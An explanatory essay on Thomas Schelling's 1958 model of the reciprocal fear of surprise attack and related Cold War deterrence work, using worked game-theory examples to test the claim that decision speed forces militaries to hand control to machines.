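# Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack and the argument that speed forces control onto machines

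## First strikes, warning time and machine decisions

In nuclear strategy, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack is the motive two armed rivals have to strike first because each fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to attack. The American economist Thomas Schelling took up the idea in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, which did research under contract to the US Air Force. He asked whether this fear alone could drive two rational sides to attack when both would prefer peace.

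Nearly seventy years later, many writers on artificial intelligence make an argument that sounds much like Schelling's. They say that decisions in war and other contests are becoming too fast for people, so rivals will have to delegate them. Delegation means letting a machine or a subordinate make a decision that a person in authority would otherwise make at the time. In both arguments, two rivals hurry because each fears the other may hurry. The arguments otherwise differ more than this resemblance suggests, and understanding how requires some Cold War background.

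### Bombers on a few airfields

For most of the 1950s, the American nuclear threat depended on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The opening history in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) describes a war plan little changed from the Second World War. In a crisis, the bombers would fly from the United States to overseas bases, load fuel and bombs, and continue to the Soviet Union. Many of those bases were within Soviet striking distance, and to save space the Air Force parked the aircraft close together, near the fuel tanks and repair shops. Albert Wohlstetter, who led a RAND study of the bases, calculated that 120 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers deployed overseas to prepare for war. The nuclear weapons were no safer than the aircraft, because 38 of the 45 American storage sites were on SAC's own bases.

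In 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 120. But a big force on the ground was also a big target, and officials who remembered Japan's surprise attack on the Pearl Harbor naval base in 1941 could easily imagine a sudden blow. Protecting the bombers properly would take years and a great deal of money. President Eisenhower's stopgap was to send the bombers up first, on good evidence that a Soviet attack was coming. He pointed out that they could still turn round once in the air, but a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off".

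Long-range missiles then cut the warning time, because a ballistic missile crosses the Arctic in about half an hour, while a bomber takes hours. The first American missiles burned liquid oxygen, which could not stay in the tanks for long, so crews had to load it shortly before launch. Schelling recalls in his foreword to the Colby and Gerson volume that fuelling some of these missiles could take longer than a Soviet missile needed to arrive.

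### A deterrent has to survive

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, turned the bomber problem into a general argument about deterrence, the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. He argued that only the weapons that would still work after an enemy attack count towards deterrence, since "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it". He disagreed with most commentators of the time, who thought that two nuclear powers deterred each other automatically because each could wreck the other.

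The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, because only an insane adventurer would risk being hit by the ten bombs. This assumed that the bombs would arrive, which was the point in question. Wohlstetter calculated that if the ten bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a shelter that could withstand being at the edge of a bomb crater, and the Soviet Union aimed its huge force at them, a given bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving.

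Survival was also only the second of six hurdles. A retaliatory force has to

1. run safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the attack,
3. get a decision to retaliate, and receive the order,
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel,
5. get past the enemy's fighters and missiles, and
6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force has to clear every one of these hurdles. At the third, a person has to decide, and the order has to get through even if the attack has wrecked the communication centres. Missile submarines looked very good at the second hurdle, but Wohlstetter thought they had severe problems at the third.

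Wohlstetter also saw that higher alert and shorter decision times guard against a planned attack but make an accidental war more likely. As a compromise, he favored the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers take off on a serious but ambiguous warning and return unless they receive a specific order to continue. If the alarm is false and a bomber's radio fails, the bomber comes home. If crews were instead told to continue unless recalled, the same two failures could lead a single bomber to start a war. Fail-safe gets the aircraft off the airfield quickly while leaving the decision to attack for later. Missiles don't allow this delay because nobody can dependably recall one after launch, so Wohlstetter expected leaders to take longer to decide to fire them.

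Late in the paper, Wohlstetter considered what happens when a first strike by either side could destroy the other's forces. He compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where a man may survive by shooting first but will probably die if he waits. His shorter version in *Foreign Affairs* (1959) brought the argument to a wide readership.

### First and second strikes

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them, such as a volley of Soviet missiles hitting SAC's airfields while the bombers were still on the ground. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Rovere's country with its ten bombers lacks this ability, but a country that can still give orders to a missile submarine after losing every airfield has it. Survivable forces are weapons that nobody needs to launch quickly to save them, and the usual example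 is a submarine that the enemy cannot find. Such forces are common. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, noted that every nuclear-armed state had ballistic missiles on submarines, road vehicles, or both.

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. For example, if two countries keep their missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, neither would gain by attacking at the start of a month-long confrontation over a blockade. Perceptions matter as well as weapons. Under Acton's definition, a crisis is unstable if either side merely believes it should strike first because the other is about to.

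Pre-emptive and preventive attacks are easy to confuse. A pre-emptive attack is a strike on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike, as in Eisenhower's plan for the bombers. A preventive attack is a strike on an enemy that the attacker expects to be stronger later. In 1954 Eisenhower considered a study that recommended thinking about deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union "in the near future", which would have been preventive. He rejected that idea but kept the pre-emptive plan, so the distinction mattered in policy. It also affects what can reduce tension, because proof that no attack is coming this week removes the reason for a pre-emptive strike but not for a preventive one.

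*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, argues that the strategists of the 1950s misread their history. War between Japan and the United States was likely long before Pearl Harbor because of the demands each government was making on the other, and attacks with no political quarrel behind them are extremely rare. The historical point seems right, but it damages Schelling's argument less than it might appear to because, as Acton stresses, he never held that mutual fear of attack was the only or even the main cause of nuclear war. He was concerned with a crisis that had already become serious for some other reason, which that fear could then turn into war.

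### The speed argument in three steps

The modern argument, at its simplest, is that rivals' machines decide faster than people can, so whoever keeps people deciding will lose, and everyone must therefore delegate decisions to machines. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) bluntly predicts defeat for any military that insists on a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it can occur. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* restricts the claim to decisions in which the difference in speed between attacker and defender settles the outcome.

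Three steps hide in this, and they are claims of different kinds.

The first claim is that a side with vulnerable forces has an incentive to act early, because it may lose them if it waits. Whether this is true depends on what each side's weapons can do to the other's.

The second claim is that the time available for a decision has fallen below the time a person needs to make it. This does not follow from the first claim, because a side can be under heavy pressure to act today rather than tomorrow, and a president can act today. People become too slow only when the time available shrinks to minutes or seconds, and how far it has shrunk has to be measured in each case.

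The third claim is that machines must therefore decide, which moves the argument from a problem to a remedy. It assumes that no other remedy would work, and that machines' decisions are good enough to be worth having sooner, since a fast answer doesn't help if it is wrong about whether an attack is under way.

Schelling's argument directly concerns only the first step. His two players are rational and understand their predicament, and they could fall into it even if they had an afternoon to think. Writers who go straight from his logic to automated command therefore need a separate argument for the other two steps, which they may sometimes have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for instance, uses the second step to reach the possibility of AI launching nuclear weapons, because it expects automated warfare to leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

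### Four conditions

Speed forces control onto machines in a particular case only if four conditions hold. These conditions combine what Schelling's and Wohlstetter's reasoning needs with what the further move to machines needs. Neither of them drew up this list, which is meant as a test for comparing very different contests.

1. Exposure: moving second costs you the means to respond.
2. Mutual reaction: each side's haste makes the other hastier.
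3. Human delay: the person is the step that costs the contest.
4. No alternative: nothing but delegation relieves the pressure.

When concert tickets go on sale at nine in the morning, first come, first served, exposure means that a fan who turns up at ten past finds no seats and can no longer do anything about it. She would happily buy her ticket over lunch if everybody else did the same, but none of them can count on that. So people log on at half past eight, then at eight. This is mutual reaction, because each early arrival gives the others a reason to be earlier still. At this stage a quick typist has as good a chance as anyone. Human delay becomes a problem when some buyers get software that completes the order form in under a second, because the time she takes to type then loses her the seat.

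Under that morning's rules, she may have to get the software too. But the fourth condition fails, because the organiser could instead hold a week-long ballot in which an entry on Friday counts as much as one on Monday. The software would then be useless. Adding twenty more concerts would help in a different way, by making a missed sale matter much less. Nuclear rivals have no organiser to change the rules, so they would have to agree on a remedy like the ballot. But either side can adopt a remedy like the extra concerts on its own, by making its forces less exposed.

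SAC's bombers are a harder case. Wohlstetter's figures clearly showed that they were exposed to attack. The two sides were probably reacting to each other, though American analysts had little evidence of this at the time and mostly assumed that Soviet planners reasoned as they did. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that if Soviet bombers also took off whenever meteors or interference showed up on radar, the two air forces would meet over the Arctic and each would conclude that the other was attacking. Acton adds that Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same. Believing that the other side will strike first is enough to sustain this cycle, which is why *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns against handing wartime decisions to AI in response to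 threats that may be only perceived and that the sellers of such systems may have exaggerated.

The claim that human delay was the problem is much more doubtful. The Gaither Committee, a panel that advised Eisenhower in 1957, wanted perhaps 500 bombers able to take off within the warning time, and the obstacles were largely shortages of crews, aircraft and runways. Under the fail-safe procedure, bombers could leave before the president decided whether to go to war, because they could still turn back. The claim is harder to judge for missiles, which shorten the warning time and cannot be recalled.

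The fourth condition failed outright. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended dispersing the B-47s to more airfields at home and building more missiles in hardened shelters. The Navy's answer was the Polaris missile submarine. Admiral Arleigh Burke, its chief, argued that a force safe from surprise would "gain time to think in periods of tension" and remove the constant pressure to strike first. Burke was competing with the Air Force for money, and the submarines still had to clear Wohlstetter's third hurdle. But the United States built them, and with submarines safe at sea, a president could wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

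## Schelling's model of mutual fear

Schelling (1960) began the chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that reprints his 1958 paper with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the householder believes the burglar wants to shoot.

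Schelling thought the same problem could arise between any partners who distrust each other. If two people own a business and either could run off with the money, each has to wonder what the other is wondering. If the police are closing in on one member of a gang, the others may want to kill him before he talks, and he may talk to save himself from them.

A small temptation to attack first, too small to cause an attack by itself, seems able to grow as each side imagines the other's thoughts. The enemy thinks that we expect him to attack, "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". Schelling allowed that people might go to war because of a vague and possibly mistaken feeling that a situation was explosive, but he wanted to know whether the temptation could grow this way between two players who reason correctly.

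### A chain of guesses

His first attempt was to write the suspicions down as a list of probabilities. P₁ is the chance that the burglar simply prefers to shoot. P₂ is the chance that the burglar thinks the householder prefers to shoot, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks that he does, and so on. The total chance that the burglar will shoot is then

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

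If the first four probabilities are 5 per cent each, they already combine to about 19 per cent. But the fifth can't be derived from the first four. The householder has to guess each one separately, until time or stamina runs out. Schelling dropped this approach because he needed a model in which a few starting numbers would determine all the later suspicions.

### The game

Schelling used a game in which two sides choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other side's.

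| | Other side attacks | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You attack** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **You hold back** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side and is the best result for both. A successful surprise attack is worth h, which is 0.5 here, and the victim loses the same amount. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning, so each side's expected payoff is 0. Two players who understand these payoffs should hold back, and Schelling assumed they would.

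Schelling then gave each side some probability, P, of attacking when it should not. Its leader might be irrational or secretly prefer war, or somebody might send off the bombers by mistake. Both sides know both values of P. P is only the danger that exists before anyone reacts to it, so including it does not settle Schelling's question, which is whether fear of P, and fear of the other side's fear, makes war more likely than P alone would.

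Suppose that P is 0.2 for each side. If both decide to hold back, there is a 64 per cent chance that neither attacks, an outcome worth 1. You are as likely to attack alone by mistake as the other side is, so the gain and loss from those two cases cancel out, and holding back is worth 0.64. If you attack instead, you have an 80 per cent chance of catching the other side unprepared, an outcome worth 0.5, so attacking is worth 0.40. Both sides therefore do better by holding back.

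If P rises to 0.8 for each side, the chance of peace falls to 4 per cent, so holding back is worth 0.04. Attacking has a 20 per cent chance of achieving surprise and is worth 0.10. Attacking is now better whatever the other side decides, so both attack and both get 0, although each would get 0.04 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

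Suppose instead that the sides are unequal, one steady with a P of 0.2 and the other erratic with a P of 0.8. For the steady side, holding back is worth −0.14 and attacking is worth 0.10, so it attacks. The erratic side would prefer mutual restraint, worth 0.46 to it, to a surprise attack, worth 0.40, but it attacks too because it can see that the steady side will.

To derive the threshold between these cases, let P be the other side's chance of attacking when it should not. Your own P doesn't affect your choice, because if you are going to attack by mistake, your decision makes no difference. So suppose that your decision takes effect.

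- Holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph.
- Attacking is worth (1 − P)h, which is h − Ph.

The term Ph appears in both lines and cancels. Holding back is better as long as 1 − P is greater than h, or

P < 1 − h.

If h, the value of a surprise attack, is 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the other will attack for no good reason. If h were 0.9, making a surprise attack worth almost as much as peace, a 10 per cent chance would be enough to cause war. If h were above 1, a surprise attack would be worth more than peace, and no level of trust would be enough to prevent war. This case matters for the race to build advanced AI.

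### All or nothing

Suppose the steady side's P stays at 0.2 while the erratic side's rises slowly. At 0.49 both sides hold back, and the game is worth about 0.26 to the steady side and 0.55 to the erratic one. At 0.51 both attack at once and both get 0. Up to a threshold between these two values, fear adds nothing to the danger of war that the two sides started with, and beyond it war is certain. Schelling described the outcome as "a pair of decisions, not a pair of probabilities about behavior".

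Schelling used the burglar example to make the point. If the risk that one man wants to shoot is enough to make the other shoot first, that risk explains what happens without further layers of suspicion. If it is not enough, both men can see that, so neither has to fear that the other will shoot out of fear.

Extra rounds of "he thinks I think" add nothing even when the players take turns. If each turn brings a fresh 20 per cent chance of an unwanted attack, the total chance is 49 per cent over three turns, which the players can just tolerate, and 59 per cent over four, which they cannot. Whoever moves first in the four-turn game then attacks immediately, because four turns carry more real danger than three. When Schelling divided a fixed amount of danger among more turns, the number of turns made no difference.

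Retellings of the argument tend to leave out the threshold. The political scientist Robert Jervis, for example, credited Schelling with capturing the danger of surprise attack in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but that describes the game only above the threshold. Below it, the same two players with the same weapons do not attack each other.

Nothing in the game depends on how quickly the players decide, so it bears on exposure but not on human delay.

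The sharp threshold makes it dangerous to deliberately manipulate the risk of war, but Schelling himself proposed doing so. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo of his that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, the main purpose should be to frighten the Soviet leaders with the risk of general war, and destroying targets should be incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that sooner or later one side would decide to take the advantage of striking first. The 1958 game supports Nitze's objection. With h at 0.5, raising P from 0.2 to 0.4 changes nobody's choice, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 makes war certain, and nobody in a real crisis knows these values.

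In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg turned the threshold into a test for actual weapons. His "critical risk" is the chance of an enemy strike at which a government would be equally willing to strike or wait. It equals the government's loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first, with both losses measured against peace. Schelling's payoffs give 0.5 divided by 1.5, or one third. This is lower than Schelling's threshold of one half because Ellsberg gave the attacker the full benefit of surprise even when the enemy was about to attack as well.

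Ellsberg applied the test to a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add a great deal to an American first strike but little to American retaliation, because a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them on the ground. The Soviet Union would then have more to fear from waiting. If the missiles lowered its payoff from being struck first from −0.5 to −1.5, for instance, its critical risk would drop from a third to a fifth. The American critical risk would fall too, because striking first would be more attractive, and Soviet leaders would know that. Ellsberg suggested that Schelling's reciprocal fear mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low, as they would be here. Submarines have the opposite effect, because an enemy gains so little by attacking first that it may prefer to wait even if it is sure that a strike is coming.

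### Gaining by being less dangerous

In a footnote, Schelling shows that the steadier side can be the one with a reason to attack first. Suppose P, the probability that a side attacks when it shouldn't, is 0.2 for a steady side and 0.6 for an erratic one. Holding back is worth 0.12 to the steady side and attacking is worth 0.20, so it attacks. The erratic side expects this and attacks too, and both get 0.

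Now suppose that the steady side loses its ability to achieve surprise, perhaps because it keeps all its bombers where the other side's radar will always see them take off. Attacking is now worth 0 to it in every case. The value of holding back also falls, from 0.12 to 0.08, because an accidental attack no longer brings it victory. But 0.08 is still better than 0, so the steady side holds back. The erratic side can see this and holds back as well. Because the steady side has made itself weaker, the chance of peace rises from zero to 32 per cent.

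With these payoffs, the remedy makes a difference only when the erratic side's P is between one half and two thirds. Below one half nobody needs it, and above two thirds the erratic side is so likely to attack that the steady side should attack even without surprise. The change also has to be visible, because an enemy who doesn't know about it will still be afraid.

Schelling concluded that a country might sensibly pay for its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep their money in a vault with two padlocks, one for each partner. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they cannot do business until both locks are on the door.

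This bears on the last of the four conditions, that only delegation relieves the pressure. Here a side that fears attack can relieve the pressure by giving something up, without a treaty or faster decisions.

### Nervous players

Schelling found the spiral he was looking for only after he assumed that the householder might shoot out of nervousness. In this version, the householder becomes more nervous as the burglar seems more likely to shoot, and being nervous makes him more likely to shoot first. The burglar notices and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the householder further.

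Simple numbers show how the model works, though Schelling didn't write out the equations. Suppose each man has a 5 per cent chance of shooting for reasons of his own, plus half the chance he sees of the other man shooting. Both start at 5 per cent, rise to 7.5, then to 8.75, and settle at 10. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 50 per cent. If each adds all of it, the chance keeps rising until shooting is certain.

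Unlike the players in the game, these men never choose between two strategies. Their reactions change how likely they are to shoot. Schelling was puzzled about whether a rational person could behave like this, since it would mean taking another look at the burglar and deciding to shoot "somewhat more probably" than before, as though adjusting a private roulette wheel.

A cabinet's chance of voting for war can rise smoothly with the danger, even if all its members are rational. If each member would vote to attack at a different level of danger, more of them do so as the danger rises, and the result also depends on who happens to be absent that day. Two such cabinets could frighten each other just as the two nervous men do. Schelling also considers a warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber, which is the subject of the rest of his chapter.

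So mutual reaction, the second of the four conditions, depends on how the two sides respond to fear. If they compare payoffs and know the risks, they may both be afraid and still not react to each other at all.

### Where the multiplier came from

In his 1958 abstract, Schelling had asked whether the chance of attack would grow through a "multiplier" effect. The word comes from the economics of John Maynard Keynes. If a government spends 100 dollars and everyone who receives money spends half of it again, total spending rises by 200 dollars. The same arithmetic takes the two nervous men from 5 per cent to 10.

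The resemblance comes from Schelling's training in Keynesian economics, according to the historian of science Benjamin Wilson, who interviewed and corresponded with Schelling before his death in 2016. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) shows that Schelling spent the 1940s, as a student at Berkeley and Harvard, building Keynesian models of national income. He was new to game theory, which he had studied for perhaps a hundred hours from a single textbook after a summer at RAND in 1957. When his surprise-attack game failed to produce a multiplier, he abandoned it halfway through the paper and returned to the mathematics he knew best, in which two quantities keep adjusting to each other.

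Economists of that school called a system stable if it returned to rest after a disturbance. A round-bottomed dish rocks and settles when nudged, while a pencil balanced on its end falls over. Wilson thinks this idea of stability explains why Schelling was so confident that deterrence would last. Schelling saw deterrence as a system that could absorb shocks, so he did not think it depended on perfectly rational leaders.

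Wilson has since drawn a more political conclusion in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). He said that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had any theory of stability. They later often used the theory to justify policies they favored for other reasons, and many had ties to the companies that built the weapons. They also argued that disarmament would be unstable because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage, a belief that suited the interests of weapons researchers.

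The order of events supports him, since Wohlstetter's group at RAND was recommending shelters and dispersed airfields by 1956. But the threshold P < 1 − h follows from Schelling's assumptions no matter who benefits from it. A more serious worry is whether those assumptions fit real governments.

### When neither side knows the other

The model's least realistic assumption is that each side knows how dangerous the other is. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) removed it in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their game, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of doing so, which may be moral or political as well as financial, but only the range in which the other's cost lies. A few governments have costs so low that they will arm whatever the other does. The rest prefer not to arm, provided they can be sure the other won't either.

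*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) presents a simpler version, in which the aggressive choice can also mean entering disputed territory. The name refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that people without a ruler attack each other partly for safety. In an example with small numbers, mutual peace is worth 0. A government that acts aggressively loses an amount of its own, spread evenly between 0 and 10 across governments, and gains 1 if the other side is peaceful. A government that stays peaceful while the other is aggressive loses 9.

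1. Governments with costs below 1 are aggressive in any case. They are 10 per cent of the total.
2. Consider a government with a cost of 1.5, which would stay peaceful if it trusted the other side. It faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 9, so staying peaceful costs it 0.9 on average. Aggression costs 1.5 but has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1, for an average cost of 0.6. It becomes aggressive, and so does every government with a cost below 1.8.
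3. The share of aggressive governments is now 18 per cent. This frightens every government with a cost below 2.44, which raises the share to 24 per cent and frightens still more of them.

The process stops at a cost of 5. Only a tenth of governments are hostile by nature, but half of all governments end up aggressive, and four fifths of the aggressive ones would have preferred peace.

If the highest possible cost of aggression is 8 instead of 10, the cutoff rises from 1 to 2 to 3 and on to 8, by which point every government is aggressive. Every government still becomes aggressive even if the gain from aggression shrinks to 0.01, so that only one in 800 is hostile by nature. This happens because being caught unprepared costs 9, more than aggression costs even the most peaceful government.

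The result here depends on the suspicions that Schelling found superfluous. A government with a cost of 4 has little to fear from the few hostile governments. It mainly fears the governments that fear the hostile ones, and the governments that fear those governments in turn. Baliga and Sjöström credit Schelling with this argument, and the opening page of his chapter does make it, although his own game contradicted it.

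Besides a few hostile governments and some secrecy, their result needs a range of other governments, each slightly less hostile than the last. Suppose that 1 per cent are hostile and all the rest have costs between 5 and 8. The average loss from staying peaceful is then 0.09, which is far too little to make any of the rest aggressive, so the fear does not spread. In general, the fear reaches everyone if F(c) × d is at least as large as c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs of c or less and d is the loss from being caught unprepared. The secrecy must also be on both sides, because the fear does not spread if everyone knows what one of the two governments wants.

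Talking can also break the spiral of mutual fear, even though governments can lie without penalty and each wants the other to disarm. In the solution that Baliga and Sjöström found, each side announces that it is a hawk or a dove. The most peaceful governments call themselves doves, and so do the most dangerous, who hope to catch the other side off guard. The fairly tough governments in the middle call themselves hawks, because they mainly want to avoid a mismatch in which only one side arms. Two hawks can then trust each other, since neither belongs to the most dangerous group. Two doves can usually trust each other, since the governments in the middle, which would have spread the fear, have identified themselves. When truly hostile governments are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

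The two economists cite Ronald Reagan as an example of the hawk, because he called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later signed arms control agreements with it. Their example of the false dove is Hitler, who accepted a limit on the German navy in 1935 with no intention of keeping to it. They also warn that talk won't help if the advantage of striking first is so large that a government would strike even a peaceful opponent.

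### Giving way

Fear can also make people less aggressive. In his lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) contrasts the games above with chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the worst result is that neither swerves. A driver who suspects that the other is reckless has more reason to swerve. The chain of suspicion therefore runs the other way. The most cautious players back off, which emboldens the bolder players and leads still more players to back off. Baliga shows that a dispute over territory turns into chicken when the losses from fighting are large enough, which might seem to describe any dispute between nuclear powers.

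In Schelling's table, each side can only attack or hold back. Governments in a crisis can usually also give the other side some of what it wants. The political scientist Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, re-examined the logic of first strikes with this third choice in mind. The usual argument is that a government might strike first despite expecting terrible retaliation, because if war is coming anyway, striking first may be the least bad option. Powell found games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. He identified four general conditions that guarantee this, and concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that together affect stability.

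With Schelling's own numbers, when P is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10. If a government had the extra choice of ending the crisis with a concession, and this left it with a payoff of 0.3, it would concede instead. Its opponent would know this and have less reason to fear an attack, so the concession might never be necessary. This works only if there is time to make the offer and the other side believes it, so it is of little use to a president whose officers report that missiles are already on their way.

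## Schelling on warning systems and haste

A warning system can give a false alarm, for example by mistaking a seagull for a bomber, or it can miss a real attack. Better engineering can reduce both errors, but the people who run a given system can only trade one for the other. If they require less evidence before retaliating, they will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms.

In the second half of his chapter, Schelling used this trade-off to produce the spiral that his game had not, this time with players who were calculating rather than nervous. A government that sees a growing danger of attack can tell its radar operators to act on weaker evidence, without having to choose outright between war and peace. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the government more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to do the same.

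Wilson recounts that in April 1958 the head of the Strategic Air Command briefed Eisenhower's National Security Council on sending bombers up at the first warning. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether the Soviet Union, unsure what the flights meant, might start a war itself.

### The price of a sensitive system

Schelling kept the payoffs of his game, in which peace is worth 1 and, if a surprise attack succeeds, the attacker gains h and the victim loses h. An attack now achieves surprise only if the victim's warning system misses it. He also added four quantities for each side.

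- R is the chance that its system detects a real attack in time.
- B is the chance that a false alarm leads it to attack. B rises with R, so Schelling wrote B = f(R).
- A is the chance that it attacks for some other bad reason, such as an irrational leader.
- P is its total chance of attacking when it should not, which is A + B − AB.

Take two identical sides, and suppose that one makes its system slightly more sensitive. There is a chance P that the other side attacks, and detecting the attack saves h. But detection is useful only to a side that has not already attacked because of a false alarm, so the benefit of a little more R is in proportion to

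P·h·(1 − B).

The cost is more false alarms. They increase at the rate f′(R), the slope of the curve that relates B to R. Each false alarm makes the side attack when it would otherwise have held back, and the difference in value between holding back and attacking is 1 − P − h(1 − R). At the best setting, the cost equals the benefit, so

f′(R) = P·h·(1 − B) / (1 − P − h(1 − R)).

If the danger P rises, the numerator of the fraction grows and the denominator shrinks, so the side benefits from accepting more false alarms for each extra attack detected. As P approaches 1 − h(1 − R), false alarms do the side almost no harm, because it is close to wanting to attack even without an alarm.

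Schelling gave no numbers for this model, so the ones here are only illustrative. Let h be 0.9, A be 0.05, and B be 0.02R/(1 − R). To detect half of all attacks, a side must then accept a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. To detect 90 per cent, it must accept an 18 per cent chance. Both sides settle near a 60 per cent chance of detecting an attack and a 2.9 per cent chance of a false alarm. Each then has about a 7.8 per cent chance of attacking, compared with 5 per cent if neither had a warning system.

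Some of this increase would occur even if the rival never had a false alarm. Suppose a side faces only the original 5 per cent danger, from a rival that detects 60 per cent of attacks. Its best setting raises its own chance of attacking to 6.8 per cent. If the rival reasons in the same way about that danger, its chance of attacking rises to 7.5 per cent. The first side's chance then rises to 7.7 per cent, and the process stops at 7.8 per cent.

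### Better off without

Both sides in the illustration would gain if they both scrapped their warning systems, but neither would want to scrap its own alone. The table shows what each side can expect when any side with a system sets it to serve its own interests.

| | Other side has a system | Other side has none |
|---|---|---|
| **You have a system** | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| **You have none** | 0.73, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.90 |

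This is another prisoner's dilemma. A side without a warning system wants one whatever the other side does, so both end up with 0.85 when they could have had 0.90. If only one side has a system, it does well partly because its mistaken attacks do it little harm. Its rival cannot see them coming, and with h at 0.9 a successful surprise attack is worth nearly as much as peace.

Warning systems can also make war less likely, because they make surprise harder to achieve and so reduce the temptation to attack on purpose. In the illustration, each side can tolerate a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for no good reason, and warning systems raise that to about 64 per cent. If A were 0.15 instead of 0.05, two sides without warning systems would attack each other at once. With the systems, each side's chance of attacking would settle at about 20 per cent, which is alarming but much better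 than certain war. Schelling makes the same point about the case in which h is greater than 1, where the two sides cannot safely abolish their systems because only the chance of detection keeps them from attacking.

If your rival's warning system becomes more sensitive, it will have more false alarms, which is a reason to make yours more sensitive too. But the rival will also be harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake will do you more harm. That is a reason to be careful, and it slows the spiral. In the illustration, the two effects almost cancel, so your best setting would barely change if the rival raised R from 0.60 to 0.65.

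With other numbers, the spiral may not stop. As with the two nervous men, it depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. In Schelling's test, the adjustments die away only if the two responses multiplied together come to less than 1. Schelling described a graph of these responses but never drew it, so Wilson solved the equations and plotted an example. His two curves crossed at one stable balance point and one unstable one.

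Oddly, each side keeps assuming that its rival's settings will stay where they are, even though the rival keeps changing them. Wilson traces the assumption to an old economic model of two competing sellers, which William Fellner, one of Schelling's teachers, had criticised as incoherent. The objection is fair, but it matters less than it might seem, because Schelling also considered two sides that each choose a setting once, in secret, knowing only what equipment the other has. If the step-by-step process has a stable balance point, the same pair of settings is an equilibrium here too, since each is the best reply to the other.

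Real governments may choose worse settings than these players do. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee describe a laboratory experiment in which subjects could pay for a signal about a possible bad event whose probability they knew. When the event was unlikely, the amount they would pay didn't fall enough as false alarms became more costly. Nuclear attack is unlikely and a false alarm could do great harm, so governments with the same bias would pay too much for warning systems prone to false alarms. But governments may not share the bias, since they have staff and years to think.

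### Improvements that backfire

Suppose that engineers halve the number of false alarms at every level of sensitivity. If both sides left their settings alone, B would fall from 0.029 to about 0.015. It falls only to about 0.021, because each side raises its sensitivity to detect more attacks now that doing so adds fewer false alarms. R rises from 0.60 to 0.68, and each side's total chance of attacking drops from 7.8 to 7.0 per cent.

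Schelling warned that some improvements would make matters worse. Take a new radar that performs like the old one up to R = 0.5, but beyond that adds only 0.04 of a percentage point of false alarms for each extra point of detection. At R = 0.60 it is plainly better, with a B of 0.024 instead of 0.030. But extra detection is now so cheap that both sides turn the system up as far as it will go. False alarms reach 4 per cent, and each side's chance of attacking rises to 8.8 per cent. (Schelling's text blames innovations that *raise* the marginal cost of detection. This looks like a slip, because in his formula the danger comes from lowering it.)

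A better sensor therefore makes both sides safer only if its owners don't use too much of the improvement to respond faster, and this would apply to an AI system as much as to a radar.

### An agreement that nobody can inspect

The obvious remedy is for both sides to agree to be less jumpy. Schelling compared them to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. Each might meet a burglar, so each is inclined to shoot on sight, and each would be safer if both agreed to hesitate a little. But a watchman who hesitates is also in more danger from a burglar. Similarly, a country that fears attack from a third country has less to gain from relaxing towards its main rival.

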